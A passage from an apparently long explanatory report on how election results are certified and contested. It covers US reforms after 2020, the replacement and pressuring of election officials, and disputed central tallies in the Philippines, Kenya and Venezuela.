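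The 2000 election suggests that legislators are more willing to intervene when their own state can decide the presidency. Florida alone decided it that year, and George W. Bush's certified lead there was 537 votes. During the recount dispute, the Republican majority in Florida's House voted to appoint his electors directly, going much further than legislators did in 2020. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the dispute before the state Senate acted. The comparison with 2020 is imperfect, because Bush was the certified winner and Trump was not.

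The law best explains why officials in different states gave such similar answers in 2020, and character helps explain why some of them gave those answers under threat. None of them was in a position to elect their candidate with one signature, so it is unknown how many would have refused if they had been.

### What Congress changed in 2022

The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 replaced the 1887 law and closed several of the routes that Trump's lawyers had tried:

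| Subject | Before | Under the 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| State rules | A state that "failed to make a choice" on Election Day could let its legislature pick a method later | Electors must be chosen under state laws enacted before Election Day, with more time for voting only after an extraordinary and catastrophic event |
| Governor's certificate | No firm deadline, and Congress could face competing slates | Due six days before the electors meet, and conclusive in Congress unless a court orders a change |
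| Objections in Congress | One representative and one senator | One-fifth of each chamber, on two limited grounds |
| Vice president | Role loosely described | Solely ministerial, with no power to settle disputes over electors |
| States that appoint no electors | Unclear whether the winning total falls | The total falls |

An objection still succeeds only if majorities in both chambers vote for it. An objection now needs 20 senators' signatures before the Senate debates it, but only seven senators voted to reject Pennsylvania's electors on January 6, 2021. The House threshold of one-fifth, or 87 members, is much easier to meet, since 138 representatives voted against Pennsylvania's electors.

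The Act also speeds up court review. If a presidential or vice-presidential candidate sues in federal court over a governor's certificate, a panel of three judges hears the case, and the losing side can appeal directly to the Supreme Court. State courts keep their usual role. Congress must accept the certificate with any changes the courts order.

In 2020 these rules would have excluded the Republican certificates of December 14, which no governor had signed. They would also have ruled out the special sessions that Trump wanted in Georgia and Arizona, and the power his lawyers claimed for Pence. In Manheim's terms, the Act works mostly by constraining people in advance and correcting them afterward. She warns that the law has no clear way to deal with officials who defy a court, and the Act does not add one. It is also uncertain whether anyone could force a future Congress to follow its own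 counting rules.

The governor's signature now matters more than it did. If a governor certifies the wrong electors, the certificate is conclusive until a court changes it, and the courts may have only six days to act before the electors vote. A governor's refusal to certify anyone would also end up in court. The Act lets state law assign the task to another official, if it does so before Election Day, but names no automatic substitute.

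The Act also does not cover the work that comes before the certificate. Counties still have to canvass and certify, and state boards still have to add up the returns. The federal deadline gives more leverage to a county that refuses to certify. In 2024 the deadline fell on December 11, and the Brennan Center warned Michigan officials that a certification delay of even a few days could put meeting it at risk. In 2028 it falls on December 13, 36 days after the election.

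## Replacing, pressuring and suing election officials since 2021

The Electoral Count Reform Act protects a result that honest officials have signed, but it does not determine who those officials are. Van Langevelde lost his place on Michigan's state board after he voted to certify in 2020. Since 2021, people who want different outcomes in future elections have replaced officials, made the job so unpleasant that experienced people left, asked judges to undo counts, and threatened to prosecute the people who conduct them, with mixed success.

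### New appointing powers in Georgia and North Carolina

In March 2021, less than three months after Trump's call to Raffensperger, Georgia's legislature removed the secretary of state as chair and voting member of the State Election Board and gave itself the power to choose the chair. A 2024 law removed the secretary from the board completely. There was a respectable argument for the 2021 change, because the secretary is a party politician and the law requires a chair who has kept out of recent party politics.

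The "reasonable inquiry" rule that the board adopted in August 2024 could have passed without this change. The chair at the time, John Fervier, voted against it. Three members passed it, two of whom legislators had put on the board earlier that year. All three held seats that the state House, the state Senate and the Republican Party had also filled under the old law, so they could have outvoted Raffensperger too.

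The 2021 law also lets the state board suspend a county's election board and replace it with one temporary administrator, who would then make alone the decisions that had required three of five members to agree. The state board must first hold a hearing and find serious failures, and it can take over no more than four of Georgia's 159 counties at a time. That cap is weak protection, since Biden's lead in Fulton County alone was many times larger than his statewide margin. The state board reviewed Fulton under this law and decided in 2023 not to take it over.

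North Carolina's legislature went further and changed which party controls the state board. The governor used to appoint all five members, with at most three from one party. Democrats had held the governorship since 2017, and Republican legislators tried repeatedly to end the arrangement, but courts blocked several laws and voters rejected a constitutional amendment in 2018. In December 2024 the legislature overrode the governor's veto of a bill, nominally about hurricane relief, that gave the appointments to the state auditor, an office that Republican Dave Boliek had won a month earlier. A panel of trial judges held the transfer unconstitutional in April 2025, but the state's court of appeals let it take effect on May 1.

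Boliek named three Republicans and two Democrats to the board. The new majority replaced the board's executive director with a former lawyer for the Republican House speaker. Boliek also picks the chairs of the county boards, so Republicans gained a majority on all 100.

The transfer sets a worrying precedent, because a legislature that can reassign the majority after each election can give it to whichever office its own party holds. Defenders can fairly point out that one party had a 3–2 majority before, and that voters elect the auditor just as they elect the governor. The stakes are higher in North Carolina than in most states because its state board can order a new election, as it did in the 9th congressional district in 2019.

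### Candidates who deny past results

Voters can also replace the officials. In May 2026 the advocacy group States United counted at least 53 candidates who had denied election results and were running for governor, secretary of state or attorney general, fewer than in other recent cycles. In 23 states, such candidates were seeking offices with a direct role in certification. Michigan Public's *In many states, election-denying candidates are running to control voting* (2026) reports that candidates made the list if they met at least one of five criteria, such as falsely claiming that Trump won in 2020 or backing efforts to undermine a result after the audits and lawsuits had ended.

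Most election deniers who reached the November ballot in competitive states lost. They ran for secretary of state in five states, and only Scott Petersen of Nebraska won, according to the Election Reformers Network's *2026 Secretary of State Results Reshape Election Oversight Ahead of 2028*. Five others lost races for governor, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Election deniers lose races for governor in key US swing states* (2026). In Arizona, the Democratic secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, defeated Alexander Kolodin, a Republican legislator who had worked on a lawsuit to overturn the 2020 result. The Arizona Daily Star's *Adrian Fontes projected to win second term* quotes Ken Bennett, a Republican former secretary of state, who voted for a Democrat for the first time since 1980 because he did not want Kolodin in charge of voter registration.

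These defeats are weak evidence that voters punish election denial, because Republicans of all kinds did badly in 2026, losing the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Iowa. States United estimated that candidates lost about 3 percentage points in 2022 by denying the 2020 result, enough to decide a close race. But a candidate in a safe Republican state, or one who needs Trump's endorsement to win a primary, may still gain from it.

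Democrats will now run, or choose who runs, at least 21 state election offices, including those in five of the seven presidential battleground states, while Republicans will do so for at least 17 (Rakich 2026, *Democrats dominated elections for the offices that will oversee the 2028 election*). This removes one danger for 2028, but officials who share a party tend to feel the same pressures. Local officials, bipartisan commissions, courts and staggered terms still limit what any of them can do alone (Stevenson 2026, *How the Midterms Hurt MAGA’s Grip on Swing-State Elections*). In Georgia, the Democrat Penny Brown Reynolds won the race for secretary of state (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution 2026, *Democrats sweep Georgia statewide offices*), but the Republican laws of 2021 and 2024 will keep her off the State Election Board.

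### Whether partisan officials tilt results

If ordinary party loyalty were enough to make officials cheat, electing a clerk from one party should help that party's other candidates. Joshua Ferrer, Igor Geyn and Daniel Thompson tested this in *How Partisan Is Local Election Administration?* (2023), using nearly 5,900 elections for local clerk. A county that elects a Democratic clerk probably votes for other Democrats anyway, so they focused on clerks' races that were almost tied. A county where the Democrat barely won should closely resemble one where the Republican barely won, apart from the clerk, so any later difference in election results is probably the clerk's doing.

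They found similar election results, turnout and policies under clerks of either party. This is the best evidence that most partisan officials do not use the office to help their side, though it cannot rule out an effect small enough to matter only in a very close election.

The finding is less reassuring about election deniers, because the study compares clerks by party and most of its elections took place before 2020, when few clerks had any reason to think the last presidential election was stolen. An average over thousands of clerks also hides the rare one who breaks the rules. In 2021 Tina Peters, the Republican clerk of Mesa County, Colorado, let an outsider copy the hard drives of her county's voting equipment to look for proof that the 2020 election was rigged. A jury convicted her in 2024.

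### Experienced officials leaving

Many officials have left without anyone removing them. *New report reveals alarming election official turnover and offers solutions*, published in early 2026 by the election policy group Issue One, covers eleven Western states, where a single county official usually runs elections. Between November 2020 and November 2025, at least one chief election official left in 211 of the 414 counties, and one Arizona county had five elections directors. About 76 percent of the departures were voluntary, 13 percent were due to term limits and only 5 percent were due to losing an election.

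Chief election officials are still leaving at about the same rate as after the 2020 election. Fifty-three left in 2025, compared with 55 in the year after that election, according to Votebeat's *Half of Western U.S. counties have lost top election officials since 2020*. Joe Gloria, who ran elections in Clark County, Nevada, for nearly ten years, said that threats grew until police were checking on his home every hour. In the Brennan Center's 2024 survey, 38 percent of local election officials reported experiencing threats, harassment or abuse.

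Some turnover among election officials is normal. Writing for the Bipartisan Policy Center in 2024, Ferrer, Thompson and Rachel Orey found that the share of local jurisdictions that changed their chief official over four years rose from 28 percent in 2004 to 39 percent in 2022. Over five years, those rates would be roughly 34 and 46 percent. The West's five-year rate of 51 percent is therefore well above the old level but only a little above the recent national one, and part of the increase came before anyone disputed the 2020 result.

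Issue One also found that 80 percent of counties with a presidential margin of 5 points or less in 2020 had lost a chief official, compared with 40 percent of those with a margin above 50 points. The group attributes the gap to harassment and scrutiny, which probably explain some of it. County size may also contribute, because populous counties had higher turnover and the most lopsided counties in the West tend to be small.

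Replacing election officials is more likely to increase honest mistakes than willingness to falsify a count. Many replacements had worked in election offices for years before they took charge. But more honest mistakes make a deliberate one harder to notice. New officials may also be less sure of the law when a crowd or a politician demands something illegal, as the Washoe County commissioners were in 2024.

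When election officials leave, people with an agenda can also take their places. Cathy Darling Allen, the registrar of Shasta County, California, retired in 2024 after nearly two decades, citing heart failure and the need to reduce stress. Her successor resigned within a year, also for health reasons. In 2025 the county's supervisors voted 3–2 to replace him with Clint Curtis, a lawyer who had claimed for about twenty years that voting machines could be rigged and who had never run an election office.

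### Griffin v. Riggs and the 65,000 ballots

A losing candidate can ask a court to discard ballots that officials have already counted. In November 2024 Allison Riggs, a Democratic justice on North Carolina's supreme court, beat Jefferson Griffin, a Republican appeals judge, by 734 votes out of about 5.5 million. Two recounts confirmed her lead. Griffin asked the state board to throw out more than 65,000 ballots. He argued that officials should never have accepted them, and did not claim that anyone had miscounted.

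| Voters whose ballots Griffin challenged | Approximate number | State supreme court, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People whose registration records lacked a driver's license or Social Security number | 60,000 | Count |
| Military and overseas voters, in a few Democratic-leaning counties, who had not sent a copy of a photo ID | 5,500 | Discard unless the voter supplied ID within 30 days |
| Overseas voters who had never lived in the state | Under 300 | Discard |

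The state board, which still had a Democratic majority, rejected the challenges in December 2024. The state supreme court then stopped the board from certifying while Griffin pursued his case. In April an appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. A week later the supreme court restored the largest group of ballots, because election officials, not the voters, were at fault for the missing numbers.

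Griffin had a serious argument about the military and overseas ballots. State law required photo identification, and the election board had exempted these voters under its own rule. A court should presumably be able to rule that an agency had no power to waive a requirement. But the voters had followed the instructions in force when they voted, and few of them could have known they needed to do more.

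On May 5, 2025, Richard Myers, a federal judge and Trump appointee, ruled that discarding their ballots under a requirement announced after the election would violate due process and treat voters in the challenged counties worse than voters in the same position elsewhere. He ordered the state to certify Riggs as the winner. Griffin conceded two days later, and the state board, which by then had a new Republican majority, issued her certificate the following week, more than six months after the election.

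The ruling probably decided who won. If none of the 5,500 voters had supplied identification in time, discarding their ballots would have reversed the result as long as Riggs had won about 57 percent or more of them, which is plausible in those counties. Griffin got that far without help from any poll worker or canvasser because several judges agreed with him.

North Carolina is also unusually open to this kind of lawsuit because its early and mail ballots carry numbers that let officials retrieve them individually. In most places, nobody can remove a ballot after it is counted. Retrieval lets officials remove the ballot of a person who turns out to be ineligible, but it also lets a losing candidate contest tens of thousands of ballots after learning how many he needs.

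### Federal demands for voter lists

The Constitution leaves elections to the states unless Congress sets rules for federal races. In March 2025 Trump tried to set such rules by executive order. He directed the Election Assistance Commission to require documentary proof of citizenship on the federal voter registration form, and threatened to withhold money from states that counted mail ballots arriving after Election Day. That October, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., permanently blocked the proof-of-citizenship requirement, ruling that the president had no power to impose it. Judges in Massachusetts and Washington state blocked other parts of the order for states that had sued.

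The Justice Department meanwhile demanded the states' full voter lists, including private details left out of public copies. It relied partly on a 1960 civil rights law, passed to expose discrimination against Black voters, that requires officials to keep election records and show them to the attorney general. Some Republican-led states complied. The department sued 30 other states and Washington, D.C., according to ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026). The last district court to rule, in Delaware, rejected the department's claim in November 2026, leaving it without a win, according to Childers (2026) in *DOJ ends winless in voter roll crusade* for Democracy Docket, a Democratic-aligned outlet.

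Another federal judge struck down the Justice Department's plan to check state voter lists against immigration databases and press states to remove voters (CBS News, *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*, 2026). The day before the election, she refused to suspend her ruling during the appeal (Berg, *DOJ Loses Bid To Revive Voter Roll Checks Ahead Of Election*, 2026).

The department continued to pressure individual officials after losing in court. Deidre Henderson, Utah's Republican lieutenant governor, who runs its elections, refused to hand over the state's full voter list because she believed state and federal law forbade it. A federal judge agreed with her. The department also investigated her and threatened her with prosecution, according to FOX 13 News. It then sent a dozen monitors to polling places in Salt Lake County. Federal monitors are a normal part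 of American elections and have no role in the count, but Henderson worried that they would frighten voters. She told reporters that Election Day went smoothly, according to KSL.

### California's 20,000 ballots

In October 2026 the Justice Department gave California a list of about 20,000 people whom it called likely noncitizens, and demanded that officials set aside the ballots of anyone on the list until that person proved citizenship. The Department of Homeland Security had made the list by checking a public copy of the state's voter roll against government records and information from LexisNexis, a commercial data company. The Justice Department sued 48 hours after delivering the list, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump loses appeals over California ballots, Homeland Security operations* (2026).

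The argument for setting the ballots aside works only if the list is accurate and officials can find the ballots. Noncitizens may not vote in state or federal elections, and officials can count a reserved ballot later but cannot remove one they have already counted. Patrick Bumatay, the appeals judge who dissented, called setting the ballots aside "limited relief." Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who obtained the list through another lawsuit, found that 42 percent of the names were not on the current voter roll and that some of the others belonged to naturalized citizens, according to KJZZ's *The Supreme Court rejects a DOJ push to separate California ballots* (2026). The appeals court saw no feasible way to separate the ballots without "potentially catastrophic effects on the entire system," as quoted in CBS News' *Appeals court rejects DOJ request to have California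 set aside disputed ballots*.

Three courts refused the request within days, the last being the Supreme Court on the eve of the election. One of the two appeals judges in the majority was a Trump appointee. The district judge, David Carter, described "a broad, ongoing pattern of attempted election interference by federal officials."

While the lawsuit went on, prosecutors also pressured the people who would count the votes. Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, warned that officials who knowingly processed a noncitizen's ballot were "opening themselves to legal jeopardy." Grand jury subpoenas ordered Los Angeles County election workers to appear on November 4, the day after the election, when they would normally be counting ballots. A judge in San Francisco barred the administration from threatening officials to make them stop processing ballots, but the appeals court later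 paused that order. The county's registrar, Dean Logan, kept counting. Officials who refused Trump in 2020 faced little risk of federal prosecution, but Logan's office had to weigh that risk against the rights of thousands of voters.

### What federal officials did after November 3

Election Day 2026 passed without the federal intervention that many election officials had prepared for. Officials do not know whether their preparations deterred it, because Republicans lost by margins that left little to dispute (Huseman, 2026, *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized*). Trump first accepted the results, but by November 9 he was asking whether anybody believed the election was honest. Nearly all high-ranking elected Republicans acknowledged their losses anyway, according to Truthdig's *Election Denialism Is Losing Steam, But It's Not Dead Yet*.

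The Justice Department dropped the California suit on November 6, a week before a hearing that might have revealed how Homeland Security made the list. Its lawyer explained that workers would have mixed the disputed ballots with all the others by then, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's DOJ Ends California Suit Over Suspected Noncitizen Voters After Midterm Losses* reported. In early December the department also withdrew the Los Angeles subpoenas, though a spokesperson said the investigation remained active, according to WSOC-TV's *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas for Los Angeles County election officials*.

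Alaska came closest to a test of how the Justice Department would respond to a close result. The state's U.S. Senate ballot included a candidate with nearly the same name as the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, and federal prosecutors suspected a scheme to split his vote. Before the results were final, the department sued over the state's certification and asked judges to freeze it if Sullivan lost narrowly. Six days after the election, the Democrat, Mary Peltola, led by a few hundred votes.

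When a county board refuses to certify, a state court can order it to do so. In Alaska's Senate race, the federal government asked a court to delay the state's certification. A judge threw out the suit, according to Homeland Security Newswire. *DOJ Moves To Drop Lawsuit Over Alaska Senate Seat* (Bublé 2026) reports that the Justice Department moved to dismiss its challenge to the results two days after news organizations called the race for Peltola. Peltola won by more than 12,000 votes, so the other candidate named Sullivan, who received fewer than 5,000, could not have changed the outcome. The criminal investigation continues, according to The Daily Beast's *Sore Loser Trump Goons Refuse to Accept Humiliating Defeat*.

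Federal investigators are also still examining the 2020 election. On January 28, 2026, FBI agents with a search warrant seized that year's ballots from a Fulton County election facility in Georgia. This could not change a result that took effect in 2021, but a similar seizure during a canvass would be far more serious, because officials could not reconcile or recount ballots they no longer held. *Democrats sue Trump DOJ for records on potential ballot seizures in midterms* (Rivas, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has withdrawn a manual that warned against taking election records from local officials before certification.

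The Fulton investigation had produced no charges by late November 2026, although the FBI had assigned 260 analysts to it, according to Frankel's (2026) opinion column *They Only Look Dead*. On November 20 two agents and two prosecutors questioned Richard Barron, who ran the county's 2020 election, for more than two hours. One of the prosecutors was Dan Bishop, the Republican who won North Carolina's rerun congressional election in 2019 and now oversees election-fraud prosecutions. Bishop went through old theories about the count and asked Barron whether any were reasonable, and Barron said no. He thought the investigators were looking for a way "to nail somebody on a record-keeping error." Almost every large election office makes a few such errors, so the officials who run the 2028 count have reason to wonder whether prosecutors will look for errors in their records too.

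## Centrally tallied elections in the Philippines, Kenya and Venezuela

In the Philippines, Kenya and Venezuela, people vote at local polling stations, as Americans do, but each country's national election commission collects the presidential totals, a job that states and counties do in the United States. A few people at the top of the commission can announce a total that doesn't match the polling stations' counts. Outsiders need those counts to detect this.

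### The Philippines, 1986

Ferdinand Marcos had ruled the Philippines for twenty years when he called an early presidential election for February 7, 1986. He ran against Corazon Aquino, the widow of a murdered opposition leader. *A Path to Democratic Renewal*, a report by the National Democratic Institute and the National Republican Institute, which sponsored a 44-member observer mission, describes how the count worked.

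Inspectors at more than 85,000 precincts counted the ballots and wrote the totals on election returns. City and provincial boards added up the returns and recorded the results on 140 certificates. The National Assembly, where Marcos's party held two-thirds of the seats, then added up the certificates and proclaimed the winner.

Because the official count took more than a week, two organizations ran unofficial quick counts. The Commission on Elections (Comelec), whose members Marcos had appointed, entered results into computers at a Manila convention center and displayed the totals on a large board. The National Citizens' Movement for Free Elections (NAMFREL), which had half a million volunteers on election day, counted only precincts for which it had a written record of the result, on a form that the election inspectors were supposed to sign.

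By Sunday evening, two days after the polls closed, Comelec's count put Marcos 150,000 votes ahead with 28 percent of precincts counted. NAMFREL's put Aquino 750,000 ahead with 46 percent counted. The counts covered different precincts, so the gap alone did not prove fraud.

At about 10:30 that night, some thirty computer operators (35 in later accounts) walked out of Comelec's tabulation center. Their spokeswoman, Linda Kapunan, said their printouts did not match the public board. The printouts showed Aquino ahead by about 46,000 votes, while the board showed Marcos ahead by about 153,000. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted an operator as saying "the generated output was not the same values as we were inputting," and called the group's statements the first direct evidence of tampering. Filipinos remember the group as the "Comelec 35," although its members worked for the government's National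 Computer Center, according to The LaSallian's *Justice of no color* (2022).

Pedro Baraoidan, who ran the tabulation, gave an innocent explanation. He said many results had arrived as summaries for whole groups of precincts, which the operators' software could not handle. With permission from Comelec's chairman, he had started adding these summaries to the board and had decided not to tell the operators. He also thought the group had planned the walkout, because hecklers in the gallery were shouting encouragement and journalists were waiting outside. A Comelec inquiry accepted his account without hearing from the operators, who were in hiding and would not meet its members.

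Baraoidan's explanation could account for the mismatch, but he said himself that he had changed the system without telling the people best placed to notice a false total. Even if the walkout was planned, the operators could still have been right about the figures. The observers thought the walkout supported their distrust of Comelec's count but did not treat it as statistical evidence.

NAMFREL's precinct forms were better evidence. In Ilocos Norte province, NAMFREL found 1,937 votes for Aquino in 29 percent of the precincts, but the National Assembly credited her with 718 votes in 99 percent of them. Unless NAMFREL's forms were wrong, somebody had removed some of her votes. In the town of Sogod, where Comelec had authorized 55 precincts, the provincial board received 58 returns. The three extra returns gave Marcos 900 votes and Aquino 9.

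If a candidate objected that certificates had been altered, the law required the Assembly to compare them with the precinct returns. Aquino's party objected to the certificates from almost every province and city, but the Assembly added them up anyway. The opposition members of its counting committee refused to sign the report, but their refusal had no effect. On February 15 the Assembly proclaimed Marcos the winner by roughly 53 percent to 47.

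NAMFREL's final count covered 69 percent of precincts and had Aquino ahead by 7,502,601 votes to 6,787,556. If the missing precincts were about as large as the others, Marcos needed only about 56 percent of their votes to catch up. He may well have received that share, since his supporters had kept NAMFREL's volunteers out of many of those precincts. The forms are therefore strong evidence that officials falsified the count, but they do not show who would have won an honest one. Even an honest count could not have fully shown which candidate had more support, because an estimated 3.5 million people, apparently mostly in opposition areas, could not find their names on the register and so could not vote.

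The Catholic bishops condemned the election, and Aquino called for a boycott of businesses owned by Marcos and his associates. On February 22, after Marcos discovered that reformist officers around defense minister Juan Ponce Enrile were planning a coup, Enrile and General Fidel Ramos broke with Marcos and barricaded themselves in military camps in Manila. Huge crowds filled EDSA, the avenue beside the camps, and soldiers would not attack them. On February 25 both candidates took the oath of office, as the Philippine News Agency's *Significance of 1986 snap election recalled* recounts. Marcos fled that night, and Aquino became president.

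The army's defection mattered much more than the walkout. Marcos's allies proclaimed him the winner six days after the operators left, and the reformist officers had their own reasons to move against him. The public would still have had NAMFREL's count and the bishops' statement if the operators had stayed, but Marcos would probably have remained in office, at least for a while, without the mutiny. According to Rappler, the operators hid until February 20, partly in Camp Aguinaldo, where the mutiny began.

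The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Edsa and governmental legitimacy* cites a survey that asked Filipinos what gave Aquino the right to govern. Sixty-seven percent chose the strength of the people, and 14 percent chose her actual election victory. The survey probably understates how much the count mattered, because many people joined the EDSA protests believing that Marcos had stolen the election.

Since 2010, scanners at Philippine polling places have counted paper ballots and printed copies of the results for parties and citizens' groups. In 2022, voters elected Ferdinand Marcos's son president.

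### Kenya, 2017 and 2022

Kenyans vote on paper. At each of nearly 41,000 polling stations in 2017, the officer in charge counted the presidential ballots in front of party agents and wrote the result on a Form 34A. The officer was supposed to send the form electronically to the tallying centers immediately. Officials in each constituency added up these results on a Form 34B, and the Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission added up the constituency totals. Its chair, Wafula Chebukati, then declared the winner.

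On August 11, 2017, the chairman of Kenya's electoral commission declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by about 1.4 million votes. Odinga claimed that somebody had hacked the commission's computers and asked the Supreme Court to annul the result. The polling-station forms should have settled the question, but three days after the declaration the commission's chief executive admitted he could not supply all of them, according to the Nation's *Key points in Supreme Court presidential petition judgement*.

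Capital FM (2017) reported that about 10,000 forms had not arrived electronically, which the commission blamed on poor network coverage. The judges rejected this explanation because the commission had known in advance that more than 11,000 polling stations lacked fast mobile coverage, and its officers could have traveled to places with a signal. The missing forms covered about a quarter of the polling stations, enough to hide an error as large as Kenyatta's lead.

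Chebukati had relied on constituency totals without checking them against the polling-station forms. The Nation's *How IEBC lost Supreme Court battle against Raila Odinga* describes how the court wrote the speech he should have given, in which he would have admitted that his results were "exclusively based on Forms 34B." The court had also ordered the commission to open its servers to inspection, but the commission withheld the logs that could have proved or disproved hacking. The judges therefore accepted that someone had broken into the system, officials had interfered with the data, or the commission had bungled the transmission and would not admit it.

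In the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission* (2017), four of six judges annulled the election without concluding that Odinga had won. They found that the commission had broken the law, particularly in transmitting the results, and that nobody could verify its total.

The two dissenters reasonably objected to annulling the election. Ndungu (2017) wrote in *Summarised Dissenting Opinion of Njoki Ndungu SCJ* that the mistakes were not deliberate and that voters should not lose their choice because of problems outside their control. The court could perhaps have ordered a recount, since the ballots were on paper. But the commission was withholding the evidence that would have shown whether the mistakes were innocent. Upholding a result in those circumstances would give any commission that had done something wrong a reason to withhold evidence.

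The Supreme Court of Kenya (2017) annulled the presidential election and ordered a new one within 60 days. A week before the new vote, election commissioner Roselyn Akombe resigned and said that it could not be credible. Odinga boycotted it because he did not think the commission had reformed. Without his main opponent, Kenyatta won with 98 percent of the vote and stayed in office.

The 2017 ruling also changed how the commission published results. In August 2022 the commission put images of the Forms 34A on a public website as they arrived, so news organizations, parties and private citizens could add up the results themselves. The Standard's *How 2017 Supreme Court annulment of presidential election is shaping IEBC's vote* linked this to the ruling.

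This time, four of the commission's seven members disowned the result and called the final tally "opaque" shortly before Chebukati declared that William Ruto had beaten Odinga by about 233,000 votes. The next day they pointed out that the published percentages added up to 100.01 and claimed that the extra hundredth of a percent represented about 142,000 votes. It represented about 1,400 and came from rounding.

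The four commissioners had a better complaint about procedure. In the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Presidential Election Petition E005 of 2022* (2022), the judges held that tallying and verification belonged to the whole commission and that the chair could not shut other members out. But only the chair could declare the result, and the judges upheld that result. Zilojo (2022) quotes their remark that, apart from an "11th-hour walkout," the four had produced no document showing that anyone had altered the result.

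The court also had officials recount the ballots from some polling stations. The recounts matched the forms at all but four stations, according to the Nation's *Judges*. Computer logs that Odinga's side offered as proof of tampering turned out to be fakes made from 2017 records. Odinga disagreed with the ruling but accepted it, and Ruto became president.

Filipinos and Kenyans who heard that insiders had walked out of a national tally had good reason to suspect fraud. In Kenya the suspicion was wrong, and people could find that out without trusting Chebukati or his four colleagues. People could not tell from the website whether polling station officers had miscounted, but the recounts tested that directly.

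The commission closed the website within three months of the election. Civil society groups sued, arguing that the public had a constitutional right to keep seeing the forms, according to Business Today. Three of the four dissenting commissioners resigned after Ruto sought to remove them, and a tribunal recommended removing the fourth. With Chebukati's term also over, the commission had no members for more than two years. New commissioners took office in July 2025 and will run the next presidential election, due in August 2027.

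### Venezuela, 2024

President Nicolás Maduro sought a third term on July 28, 2024. Venezuela's National Electoral Council (CNE) would not let the opposition register its primary winner, María Corina Machado, or its second choice. The opposition's third choice was Edmundo González, a retired diplomat. Most people the Carter Center's observers met thought the council favored the government.

They had more faith in its voting machines, for reasons that The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) explains. Experts from both sides had examined the software, and each of the 30,026 machines produced a good deal of paper:

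1. After each vote, the machine prints a slip, which the voter checks and puts in a box.
2. When voting ends, poll workers and party witnesses sign on the touchscreen.
3. The machine prints a tally sheet, called an *acta*, with the totals, the signatures and security codes.
4. It sends the totals to one of two national centers in Caracas and prints more copies of the sheet for the witnesses.
5. At about half of the machines, poll workers open the box and count the slips in public.

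Like an American poll tape, the first copy of the tally sheet exists before any total leaves the polling station.

The central tally was much less open. Only three officials could see the results as they arrived. Party representatives could watch the progress of the transmission from another room but could not see the votes. Just after midnight the CNE announced that, with 80 percent counted, Maduro had 51.2 percent and González 44.2. It claimed that a cyberattack had prevented it from publishing the results for each polling station.

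The CNE's second announcement, on August 2, undermined that excuse. It gave Maduro 6,408,844 of 12,335,883 votes and covered 96.87 percent of the tally sheets, according to MOE's *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024), published in Colombia. If the CNE had really added up that many sheets, it had the figures it said it could not publish.

By then the opposition had published its own copies of the tally sheets. Witnesses and other volunteers had collected 24,533 of them, or 81.7 percent of the total. On those sheets González had 67.1 percent of the vote and Maduro 30.4 percent.

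The missing sheets could not have changed the winner. They may well have favored Maduro, because the CNE required party witnesses to be registered at the polling station where they served, which made it harder for the opposition to place witnesses in government strongholds. But even if he won every vote at the missing machines, and those machines took as many votes on average as the others, González would still have won by about 55 percent to 43. The assumption about size is reasonable, because turnout was 60 percent on the published sheets and 59 percent nationally, according to the CNE. NAMFREL's 1986 count could not rule out a different winner in this way.

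The government said the sheets were forgeries but offered no evidence. The Carter Center examined the published sheets and several physical copies and found all the required security features. External auditors and academics also judged the published sheets genuine. The CNE had received its own copy of every sheet, so the government could easily have exposed a forgery by showing a copy that differed, but it never did.

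The CNE also canceled three audits that could have tested its claim about a cyberattack. Chamorro's *The records confirm that Edmundo Gonzalez obtained 70% of the votes* reports that Jennie Lincoln, who led the Carter Center's mission, said there was no evidence of a hack. CBS News reported that an expert from the mission told the Organization of American States that the ruling party and others involved knew "the truth."

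Few people in Venezuela's central system could block an announcement of results in 2024. Juan Carlos Delpino, a CNE member, had complained before the election that the chair was making decisions without calling meetings, but he could not stop an announcement. Neither could Smartmatic, which had supplied the earlier machines but left Venezuela after a dispute with the council over the results it announced in 2017. The witnesses who took home their copies of the tally sheets mattered most.

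Maduro asked the Supreme Court to review the election. The court said that its experts had confirmed his victory, but it let no opposition or independent observers watch them and published no evidence. The Carter Center's *Center Finds Democracy Thwarted in Venezuela* reports that security forces put down protests and González went into exile. Maduro began his new term on January 10, 2025, and held power until January 2026, when United States forces captured him and took him to New York to face drug charges. The operation did not put González in office.

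### Evidence and the people who act on it

| Election | Local records outsiders had | What they established | Who acted | Who took office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1986 | Precinct forms from 69 percent of precincts | Strong signs that officials had falsified totals, but not who won | Soldiers and crowds | Aquino |
| Kenya, 2017 | An incomplete set of polling-station forms | Nobody could verify the total | The Supreme Court, which ordered a new election | Kenyatta |
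| Kenya, 2022 | Images of the polling-station forms online | No sign that anyone had altered the total | The Supreme Court, which upheld the result | Ruto |
| Venezuela, 2024 | Signed tally sheets from 82 percent of machines | González had won easily | No Venezuelan court or commander | Maduro |

Venezuela had the strongest evidence that the announced winner had lost, but the evidence had the least effect there. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the 2017 election without any proof that the wrong man had won. Who received the evidence explains this difference better than how strong it was. Kenya's court could rule against a sitting president, whereas Maduro's government controlled the courts, the armed forces and the election council, so everyone with the legal power to correct the result answered to Maduro, the announced winner.

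Marcos had similar control over the National Assembly and Comelec, but he lost power because part of his army deserted him. Venezuelans protested too, but the country's military commanders stayed loyal to the government. Splits in an army are hard to predict and dangerous for everyone involved.

Evidence may still influence whether people act. Commanders are probably more likely to abandon a president, and protesters to risk their lives, if they believe he lost. Venezuela's tally sheets made Maduro's claim to have won implausible and gave foreign governments a reason not to recognize him. In Kenya in 2022, the forms made it harder to overturn a sound result with a false accusation.

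Election officials can give witnesses signed copies of local results and publish those results at once. Some researchers want to go further with end-to-end verifiable voting, which lets voters check that the count includes their own ballots. None of these measures can make a president obey a court ruling. In 2017 Kenyatta called the judges who had annulled his victory crooks. He still went through with the new election, although the court had no police force of its own to compel him.

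## What election offices have already automated

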